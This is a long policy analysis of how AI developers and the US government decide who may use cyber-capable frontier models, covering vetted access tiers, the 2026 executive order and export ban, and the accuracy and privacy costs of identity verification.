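Such training would help if an agent strayed towards the wrong server, but it would not reveal that a user had lied about having permission to test a bank. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio put more weight on controls outside the model. He said customers should watch what an agent does and limit what it can reach on their own networks. A malicious customer has no reason to adopt these controls.

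### Duties after approval

Anthropic requires participants to let it retain data about their use so that it can look for misuse. This is a drawback for security teams, whose requests may describe flaws they have not yet fixed. Organisations that already had a retention exemption for Anthropic's strongest models can use the programme internally without having their data retained. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control.

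Monitoring is harder when customers reach the model through another company. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts AI models, does not yet support human review of automated safety alerts, so on Bedrock Anthropic admits only customers with a retention exemption. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access to its permissive models for customers who wanted no data retained, particularly on outside platforms, where it knows less about who is using the model and why.

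Both companies have tightened their login rules. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required everyone with an individual Daybreak account to use a hardware security key, a physical device that confirms a login. Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins for Defense Access from 15 December. It will also ban long-lived API keys, the codes that let a program use an account without a person logging in, because a thief who copies one can use the account from anywhere. Anthropic keeps a workspace inactive until its settings meet the requirements, but it asks the organisation to attest that background checks and device controls are in place.

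Red Team and Specialized customers may add only people from the team named in their application. If a company using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all of its workspaces lose their special access until it removes enough users.

#### Passing the capability to customers

Access normally covers a participant's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for a client needs separate approval for each service and must send the client only finished work that the firm's own staff have reviewed. The client may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Serving clients without approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

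In October, Anthropic was approving only such staffed services. By December it was also accepting applications for "constrained" defensive products, which customers can use without directing the model or seeing its raw output. It still does not accept products that let customers prompt the model freely.

OpenAI has made exceptions to the resale ban. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks may build the models into security products and client services. These partners could extend access to thousands of organisations that would never apply for it directly, but OpenAI then depends on each partner to notice when a client misuses the product.

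Another option is to give users the model's output instead of access to the model itself. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Mythos 5 was available inside Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches. Sharing a patch is much less dangerous than sharing a model that writes exploits, although a skilled attacker can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes.

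### Biology

The Cyber Verification Program leaves Anthropic's biology safeguards in place at every tier, so a vetted penetration tester faces the same restrictions on questions about biological viruses as anyone else.

OpenAI announced a separate scheme, the Life Science Research Special Access Program, when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The scheme was meant to give trusted institutions working on biodefence and other life sciences a less restricted version of the model.

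The cyber tiers would not transfer neatly to biology. A penetration tester can show written permission from a system's owner, but a biologist who asks how a virus spreads has no equivalent permission to show. Software companies can also patch a flaw within days of learning about it, while a new vaccine takes much longer. But many biologists work at universities or companies with safety committees, and a developer could ask such a committee to confirm that a project exists and that the laboratory is equipped to do it safely.

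### Proposals for allocating access

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sets out the reasoning for such programmes. It calls the idea differential access, which means giving defenders a capability earlier, or in a stronger form, than potential attackers. The paper describes three approaches for developers: promoting low-risk tools to everyone, managing access to more dangerous ones according to who the user is, and denying access to the most dangerous by default, with exceptions for a few defenders.

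Anthropic has used three levels of access. It leaves code review open to the public, vets people who want to analyse malware, and at first gave Mythos Preview only to its Glasswing partners. Early access helps only defenders who have the staff to install patches.

Toh and Jain's three-tier scheme is based on ratings of the AI system rather than the user. A system rated 3 for capability goes into the top tier whatever its other ratings. Anthropic instead offers the same Mythos model at all three of its tiers and varies the safeguards with the user's work.

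Anthropic's method suits dual-use work better. Under Toh and Jain's rule, someone analysing malware would face the same entry requirements as someone attacking a test copy of a power grid, because both use the same model. Their rule would be more useful earlier, for deciding whether a model needs restrictions at all.

### Moving up a tier

Neither company has published a rule that moves users to a higher tier after a set period without violations, as North Carolina does for new drivers after six months without a conviction. A Defense Access customer can apply for Red Team Access, but qualifies with accreditations, certificates and samples of work. OpenAI's April programme offered higher tiers to existing members who were willing to authenticate themselves further.

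Some of the evidence reflects past conduct. A CVE credit shows that someone found a flaw and that it was publicly recorded, and a client reference suggests that earlier tests went well. But applicants build that record outside the programme. Anthropic's published rules include no promise of promotion for a customer who has used Defense Access responsibly for a year.

Glasswing's members come closest to an exception, since they went straight into the most permissive tier. But they qualified because their software was important and they had already been vetted, not because they had completed a probation period.

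A developer could use the retained data to run a probation period, checking whether a team tested only the systems it had listed, responded to warnings and kept its account secure. This record would be better evidence of the team's conduct than an exam certificate. It might also help a small firm that works carefully but has no accreditation. The developer would still need the identity and business checks, because attackers can build a clean record too.

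Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a customer's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, but it has not published a way for customers to earn a tier through good conduct.

### What the published results measure

Glasswing has the largest reported results. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June 2026, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) later reported that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source code up to October. More than 33,000 have so far received a high or critical rating.

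Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times greater, because the partner figures come from a survey of only some partners. That estimate could be wrong if the partners who answered had found more than those who didn't. The survey may also count some flaws twice, because different partners can scan the same shared code. Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, which explains its public record of disclosed flaws, notes that three totals fell in November 2026 after Anthropic discovered that many reported findings were duplicates. That correction concerned reports to software maintainers, not the partner survey.

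Software flaws put users at risk until maintainers fix them and users install the new version. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports patches as well as discoveries for its open-source work. Across 65 projects, OpenAI and its partners identified 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches. Maintainers accepted 458 of the patches, or 69%, which is about one for every four issues. The share of real issues fixed may be higher, because some of the issues may have been false alarms and one patch can fix several. OpenAI separately says its scanning tool, Codex Security, had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 high or critical flaws by April.

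These are substantial benefits to defenders, but patch counts do not measure how much misuse the access controls prevented. If OpenAI had released its cyber models to everyone, the same defenders could have found and fixed the same flaws, so the counts might have been just as high. Vetting is meant to stop attackers from using the models while defenders fix those flaws.

Membership figures have the same limitation. Admitting thousands of people shows that the programme is widely available, but not how many attackers applied, how many got in, or what those who were refused did next. To estimate how much misuse the programme prevented, researchers would need to follow rejected applicants, as the Californian studies followed people who had failed to buy handguns, and find a way to detect attacks prepared with a different model.

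Even the defensive benefit has not yet been large enough by Anthropic's standard. When it launched a wider security effort in October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". In June, it had already identified checking, reporting and patching flaws as the bottleneck, because these took longer than finding them.

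### Wide access or a small chosen group

OpenAI's first argument for wide access is fairness. It does not think it practical or appropriate for anyone to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Attackers also target small organisations, which are unlikely to be on a list of strategically important companies. In February OpenAI expected other developers, including makers of open-weight models, to offer strong cyber capabilities soon. Security teams still waiting for approval by then will have worse tools than attackers who did not seek it.

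A town council with no security staff needs support as well as permission to use these capabilities, so wide access is much more useful when support comes with it. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion, by OpenAI's own valuation, to subsidised access, training and technical support. Local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers are among those who can ask for help.

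The argument for limiting access to a small group is that a few organisations can protect many others. Anthropic chose Glasswing's second group of partners because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If one of these companies fixes a widely used product, its customers benefit without using the model themselves. Recruiting thousands more people to look for flaws also helps less when maintainers already struggle to fix the ones they know about.

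Each additional member adds an account that someone could steal or misuse. If each approved organisation has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one is about 18% with 200 members and over 99% with 5,000. The developer of a large programme therefore has to plan for some breaches, but may limit the damage by catching the intruder quickly and closing the account.

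Limiting access to a small group makes most sense in the first months after a capability appears, when attackers have no equivalent model and a few widely used products still need urgent repairs. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Once attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere, restricting access does less to stop them and more harm to the honest defenders it excludes.

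Anthropic's and OpenAI's access programmes have become more alike. Anthropic opened Mythos to vetted individuals in October, while OpenAI reserves its most permissive models for a higher tier within its large programme. New capabilities still call for a cautious start. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. Giving such a model to a few maintainers first, then to other defenders on a published timetable, would limit early misuse without making most defenders wait indefinitely.

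A timetable would also reduce the developers' influence over competition between security companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage alongside talent, data and infrastructure.

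## Government decisions about who may use a model

Until June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic chose which customers could use their most powerful models. That month the US government began to influence those decisions. President Trump ordered a voluntary review of new models, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI limited a release to about 20 customers at the administration's request.

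### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Under the order, officials measure a model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".

A developer that takes part gives the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", who get it before the public. Developers and officials choose the partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such models where appropriate.

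The order expressly does not authorise the government to require a licence for releasing a model. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that Trump had cited no statute allowing such a requirement, and expected the courts to block any attempt to impose one without a plausible legal basis. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, which is standard wording in executive orders. A company left off the partner list therefore cannot sue under the order alone, though its rights under other laws are unaffected.

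### The ban on foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had introduced both models days before and presented Fable as a safer version of Mythos for general use. The directive barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the ban took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone.

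Nationality is a poor guide to how dangerous a person is, because it doesn't indicate their skill or intentions. The directive excluded a Canadian protecting a hospital in Ohio but would have allowed an American extortionist to use the model.

The government was worried about a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from doing certain cyber work. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The law firm knew of no earlier case of the United States using export controls this way.

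Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, read Amazon's analysis of research on Fable and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). Officials may have had evidence that Stamos had not seen, but if so, they did not publish it.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable stayed offline. Mythos 5 is the more powerful model, but a few known organisations are easier to watch than the general public. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and users worldwide got Fable back the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according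 to Fortune (2026).

Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that selected US organisations had access with the government's approval, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for the other members of Project Glasswing, including foreign ones. Anthropic has since opened Mythos to other vetted users, but still reviews applications for its Specialized tier with the government.

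Anthropic's legal options were probably limited. Export rules generally let a company appeal within the Commerce Department, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under those rules from the law that companies normally use to challenge an agency in court. The ban ended through negotiation.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and planned an open launch. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which Altman told staff that a limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model". Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had expected to stagger the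 release, but not to need government approval for each customer.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had. O'Brien reported that only customers the administration had approved could use the model. OpenAI wrote more mildly that it had told the government which partners were participating. In July a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' AI releases (republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). But whether or not they call it approval, officials have a veto if they see a list of customers and the developer removes anyone they object to.

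Legally, OpenAI agreed to a request, but it did so two weeks after the Commerce Department forced a competitor's models offline. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner sees that ban as an implicit threat to every developer. He cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, 12 days after the preview began.

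OpenAI had judged that the model did not cross its own risk threshold, so the government was evidently applying a different standard, which it did not publish. A customer denied access had nobody obvious to appeal to, because the government could say that OpenAI chose its own customers and OpenAI could say that it was following the government's wishes.

### The trusted partner list

The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the review framework. It briefed large technology companies the next day but did not publish the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the models covered, the thresholds and the list of trusted partners were secret. According to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), the plan exempts some open models.

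By September companies were competing for places on the list, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than 25 organisations from left and right asked Trump that month to publish the framework. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) noted that officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. Some in the industry told Semafor that these developers might stay out of the review because they knew too little about it.

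The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). It has no announced end date, so early access to covered models still depends on unpublished rules, at least for participating developers.

Trump and six companies later signed a separate, nonbinding accord in September that added duties for developers on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). These commitments cover how companies manage their models and do not restrict whom they choose as customers.

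### Comparison with a driving or gun licence

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Trusted partner list | Driving or gun licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Export controls | None; a government request | Executive order citing no AI licensing statute | Statute |
| Voluntary for the developer or seller? | No | Formally | Formally | No |
| Who sets the criteria? | Commerce Department | The administration | Government, working with developers | Mostly legislatures |
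| Are the criteria public? | Only the nationality rule | No | No | Yes |
| Can a refused party appeal? | Probably within the department; little scope in court | No known route | No known route | Usually |
| How did it end? | Government lifted the controls on 30 June | Government reportedly cleared a broad launch by 8 July | Still operating | Continues until expiry or withdrawal |

A security company that is not on the trusted partner list cannot tell whether it failed a requirement, applied too late or was never considered. Under driving and gun laws, people can look up the requirements or challenge a decision. A teenager in North Carolina can look up how many months she must wait and how many hours she must practise for a driving licence. A gun buyer who fails the FBI's check can ask for the reason and challenge a mistaken record. When a judge removes someone's guns under a red-flag order,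 the owner gets a hearing within weeks.

New York's Sullivan Act is a closer match because it let the police judge each applicant's reasons without a uniform standard. This discretion lets officials consider facts a checklist would leave out, but it also makes an unfair refusal hard to prove.

Keeping parts of the benchmark secret makes sense, because published test tasks could teach attackers new methods and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. But neither risk requires the government to hide its criteria for giving companies early access. It could publish them without naming the partners, whose accounts would be attractive targets.

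The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for access based on what an organisation does. It also objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres assess the evaluations, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and defence contracts, which should limit the extra delay.

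### Who should hold the power

A developer has a commercial interest in who gets its models first, so it may favour large customers, and the public cannot vote its managers out. Elected officials can in principle weigh a small water company's interests against a bank's.

The government also has intelligence that developers lack. It might know, for example, that a seemingly legitimate security firm is a front for a foreign spy agency. Officials can test a model against government systems and repair those systems before outsiders get the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that early review may reveal vulnerabilities and ways to abuse a model sooner. It warns, however, that a voluntary review misses developers who decline to join, and that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract attackers.

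Even some of those the government restricted accept that it needs some power over access to models. Anthropic, quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and fair process set out in law. Conner, a sharp critic of the administration, concedes that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

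Most of the objections are to how the administration used its power. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that appointees were deciding "company by company" without a law, a process or oversight. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration, called the system "almost vibes-based" in remarks that PYMNTS quoted from Politico. Officials finished the framework after these criticisms were made, and it may contain clearer standards, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

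Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines officials giving the Republican Party early access to a model before an election but refusing the Democrats, or holding back one company's model while clearing one from a rival that the president's family had invested in. The James Madison Institute worries that officials who can block a developer's revenue could extract concessions from it, including limits on its models' output.

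Anthropic had particular reason to suspect unequal treatment. The Pentagon had labelled it a national security risk after it raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war, and the company was suing the government. However, the administration also restricted OpenAI, with which it had less hostile relations, so retaliation alone does not fully explain the restrictions. The administration imposed a compulsory ban on Anthropic but made a request to OpenAI. If it published its reasons for both decisions, it would be easier to tell whether this difference was due to the models or the companies.

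#### Costs to other defenders

Excluding foreign users can make Americans less safe too. Hospitals in Germany and Ohio may run the same software, so a flaw found in one country can be patched in both. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that in September the White House asked the two companies to withhold models from British government testers until US systems were secure. Washington benefits from patching American systems first, but the delay also postpones an independent check on the models.

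Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber ability by only six to seven months. If a comparable open model arrives on the same date whatever the US government does, 30 days of exclusive government access use up about 15% of the time that other defenders would have had to prepare. Officials can repair their own systems in those 30 days, while defenders such as community banks wait for access.

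Large companies may gain most from the arrangement. They attended the briefings, and trusted partners can build products with a new model before their competitors see it. Comcast's employees complained of this commercial advantage, and it remains when the government chooses the partners. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggests that banks may start to treat the government's test as a seal of inspection. A small developer that knew too little to join the review could then lose customers, even though the law lets it release its model freely.

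OpenAI said this process should not "become the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI isn't neutral, since it earns more when more people can use its models. It also limits its most permissive models to vetted customers. Its argument is therefore strongest against blanket limits on a general-purpose model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and weaker against government advice on who should get a tool built to write exploits.

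A law could preserve the benefit of government intelligence while limiting the government's discretion. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. To cover decisions about individual customers, such a law would also need published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. A judge could examine classified evidence in private if an open hearing would expose a source.

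### Rules in other countries

China's government can veto AI products its citizens use, according to the James Madison Institute. Such a veto keeps a product from everyone, whereas the American directive tried to separate users of the same model by nationality. Child-safety laws separate users by age. To apply either distinction, a developer must establish facts about its users, which Anthropic could not do quickly enough in June.

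## Checking who a user is

Anthropic and OpenAI now ask some users for a government document and a selfie. These checks would have only partly helped to enforce the nationality ban in June, because both companies accept a driving licence, which normally shows a name, a face and a date of birth but no nationality. Axios described OpenAI's cyber programme in April as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. The safety of that approach depends on how accurate the checks are and what they can prove.

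### From document to decision

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes the procedure for individuals. Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or during a routine check. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may then have to take a live selfie with a phone. The document must be the physical original, undamaged and in date. Anthropic does not accept scans, student cards, temporary paper documents or digital licences.

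Persona, a verification company, runs the checks. Systems of this kind generally perform three tests, according to *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026). Software checks the image of the document for signs of forgery. A face-recognition program compares the selfie with the photo on the document. A liveness test checks for tricks such as a printed photo or a mask held up to the camera. The face comparison produces a similarity score, and the operator sets the minimum score needed to pass. A higher minimum stops more impostors but also rejects more honest users.

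Some checks also read the chip in an electronic passport. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) explains that the chip can supply a facial image and data digitally signed by the issuing government. Changing the data invalidates the signature, so the chip provides much stronger evidence than a photograph of a plastic card. Ordinary American driving licences have no such chip, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's instructions mention chip reading.

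If the check fails, Anthropic lets the user try again and then ask its staff to look at the case. OpenAI is stricter. Its *API Organization Verification* lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts may lead to blocked access. OpenAI's staff cannot override a result or explain a particular decision, but a person who fails keeps the access they already had.

Persona then stores the document image and the selfie. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them. It can view the records, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy the images to its own systems. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic wrote that Persona must delete the data in line with Anthropic's retention limits and the law, but gave no number of days, so a user could not tell how long a passport photo would stay on file.

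### What a verified identity proves

A developer can use document checks to check whether an applicant is a real person and is the person named on the document. The developer may also want to know that she does the work she claims to do and means no harm, which document checks can't establish.

Suppose a woman applies for help with testing hospital networks. The liveness test is evidence that a living person is in front of the camera, and the document and face match connect her to a name. These checks don't show that she tests networks professionally, so the developer also needs evidence of the kind Anthropic asks of penetration-testing firms. Even a genuine client contract covers only the hospital that signed it, and she could attack a different one. The developer has to infer her intentions from her past conduct and from what she later asks the model to do.

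OpenAI distinguishes confidence in who is using a model from confidence in which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. In its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, it acknowledges that collecting identification and details of professional use is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Anthropic's help page has a section for people whose accounts were banned after they passed verification.

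### Verifying an organisation

A company can't be verified with a face photo, as a person can. When OpenAI introduced organisation checks in April 2025, it asked for a government ID from one person, as reported in Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). It now has a separate business check, which may require the company's legal name, registered address, tax or registration number and official documents. OpenAI may compare these with government registers and screen the company for legal and other risks. It may also ask for evidence that the applicant is authorised to act for the company, since anyone can copy a real firm's details from a public register.

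OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out how companies get access under its cyber programme. A company fills in a form, and Persona emails the contact named there to carry out a "Know Your Business" check. OpenAI then assesses for itself whether the company is eligible and suitable. If OpenAI approves the company, it tells it which tier, models and products its staff may use. The special access is off by default, and an administrator turns it on for approved people or projects.

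Fraudsters can register companies too, so the suitability assessment matters more than the register. The assessment also leaves more to OpenAI's judgement, because one factor is the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. Judging that is harder than checking a registration number, and it fits poorly with OpenAI's stated aim of using clear, objective criteria.

OpenAI relies on the business to choose suitable employees. Checking the business and its contact person doesn't establish the identity of everyone who later sends a request.

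### Connecting the identity to each use

An identity check may take place months before a user asks for something dangerous, so each login has to show that the user is the person the developer checked. A password is weak evidence of this because a thief can use it from anywhere.

When an individual Daybreak member registers the hardware security key that OpenAI requires, the key creates a private code, which stays inside the device, and a linked public code, which OpenAI stores. At each login, OpenAI sends a random message, the key signs it with the private code, and OpenAI checks the signature with the public code. The key signs only for the genuine website's address, so a fake login page can't collect anything that would work on the real site.

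OpenAI accepts only keys whose private code cannot be copied to another device, so a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify. The account must also use the stricter settings described in OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), which disable passwords, block account recovery by email or text message, and shorten login sessions. If email recovery were allowed, someone who took over the user's email could reset the login.

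These settings can also lock out the account's owner. A member who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff cannot restore it. A member who turns the settings off can lose Daybreak access and have to verify their identity again. The key proves only that someone has it, so the check fails if a member lends it to a colleague.

OpenAI requires organisations at the Red tier to use single sign-on, so employees log in through their organisation's own system and lose access when it closes their accounts. By default, programs that use GPT-6 Cyber must also connect from approved network addresses. But a program's access code identifies a project, which several people may share, so the organisation would need its own records to tell which of them sent a request.

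Verification can also fail through no fault of the user. OpenAI found a technical fault in its process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts, and told their owners to reapply.

### How often the checks go wrong

An identity check can reject an honest user or accept an impostor. The US Department of Homeland Security measured both errors at a laboratory in Maryland, testing the document check, the face match and the liveness test separately.

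The document checks did worst. The department tested seven products on genuine licences from Maryland and California and on fakes from its investigators. Five of the seven accepted more fakes than the department's limit allowed, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes. The best overall, from Microblink, accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents. Incode's product rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.79% of fakes, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. These figures may not apply to passports or other countries' cards, and criminals' fakes may be less convincing than a government laboratory's.

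Face matching was better. The department tested 16 products with 1,632 volunteers, and ten met its minimum standards, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. But for the median product, false matches were 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the person on the document. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that only seven products had an acceptable rate in this harder test. The harder test is more realistic, because someone using another person's passport is unlikely to choose one belonging to a person of a different age and sex. Shufti, one of the better vendors, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 attempts by demographically similar impostors, or 0.02%.

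Among 18 liveness products, one from Identy.io caught every fake but wrongly rejected 6% of real people.

An honest user has to pass all three tests, so the errors add up. Take the Microblink document check, the Identy.io liveness test and a face match from Paravision, which reported false rejections below 0.08%. If the errors were independent, the share of honest users rejected at the first attempt would be:

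1 − (0.9685 × 0.94 × 0.9992) ≈ 9%

That is close to what the US General Services Administration found when it tested complete products outside the laboratory. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 people, who used their own phones to try five commercial products. The best product wrongly rejected 10.5% of them, three others rejected between 14% and 16%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. The participants did not learn whether they had passed, so they had no reason to retake a bad photo. If failures were independent, a second attempt would cut 10.5% to about 1.1% (0.105²). But some people will fail every time, for example because the software can't read their kind of document.

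#### Differences between groups

Fatima and colleagues also calculated how far each group's rejection rate could differ from a product's average by chance. One product rejected 15.8% of people overall, but it rejected Black participants and those with the darkest skin at rates above 21.3%, the top of its chance range. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants unusually rarely. Two products' rates stayed within the chance range for every group, but for one of them the range ran from 6.4% to 22.2%. That product could have rejected a group 50% more often than average without being classed as unfair.

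False matches vary between groups too. In 2019 NIST, the American standards institute, found demographic differences in most of the face-recognition algorithms it tested. Verihubs, a verification company, cites an example from a later NIST report. At a threshold that falsely matched 1 in 25,000 Polish men aged 35 to 50, the false match rate for Nigerian women aged 65 and over was about 1 in 35, roughly 700 times as high. An older Nigerian woman is much easier to impersonate at that threshold. Verihubs adds that false rejections differ more between algorithms than between groups, so choosing a better product can help more than adjusting a bad one.

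#### What the errors mean for an access regime

Even an error-free check would let through a malicious person using her own passport. A check with errors stops some of these people, but only by accident and at the same rate as everyone else. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, 100 of them malicious, a product that rejects 10.5% would initially turn away about 1,040 honest applicants and 10 or 11 malicious ones.

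Identity checks can still reduce misuse by deterring people and helping later investigations. They can also reveal applicants on a sanctions or ban list. A developer should judge the checks by these effects and shouldn't count each rejected applicant as a prevented attack.

### Costs to honest users

Requiring a physical government document excludes people who don't have one, and citizens of countries that the AI developer doesn't support. OpenAI does accept residence permits and employment authorisation cards, which helps migrants. But a valid document may not be enough. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a solo developer describes submitting a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for an account in English, and being locked out for a mismatch before they could use a passport with the matching English name. This is one person's account, but it illustrates the danger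 of combining automated decisions with a rule against manual overrides.

Collecting identity documents also creates a risk of theft. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that intruders at an outside customer-service company might have obtained government ID photos that about 70,000 users had submitted for age-related appeals. The theft of an ID photo is harder to remedy than the theft of a password, because users can't change their face or date of birth. Keeping images for appeals helps people whom the system has wrongly rejected, but it prolongs the risk of theft.

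longform.social reports that researchers found 53 megabytes of Persona's source code on a public government-related server. The code contained no user data, but it could help an attacker look for weaknesses. Some developers also distrust the chain of companies involved. In another forum thread, *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, one complained that Persona could pass personal data to service providers with whom users have no agreement.

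Users lose their anonymity as well. Anthropic promises not to use identity data for marketing or training, but it will disclose the data when a valid legal process requires it. Disclosure may help the police find an extortionist. It could also expose a researcher looking for flaws in her own government's surveillance software, so she may decide not to ask for access.

### Proving one fact without giving a name

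Privacy-preserving credentials reduce some of the risks of identity checks. A trusted issuer checks a person once and gives her a digitally signed record, which she keeps on her phone. She can then prove one fact from it to a developer, such as that she is a certified penetration tester. She does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a valid signed record contains that fact and reveals nothing else. The issuer need not learn where she uses the credential, and the developer holds no passport photo that could be stolen.

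Mobile driving licences already let the holder choose which fields to share. Anthropic and OpenAI don't accept them and require the plastic card, which reveals everything printed on it.

The difficulty comes when the developer has to ban someone. If every proof looks new and unconnected to the last, a banned user can open another account with the same credential, and the developer cannot recognise her. One solution is to give each user a fixed pseudonym for each developer. Let k be a secret number in her credential, and F a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse:

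pseudonym = F(k, developer's name)

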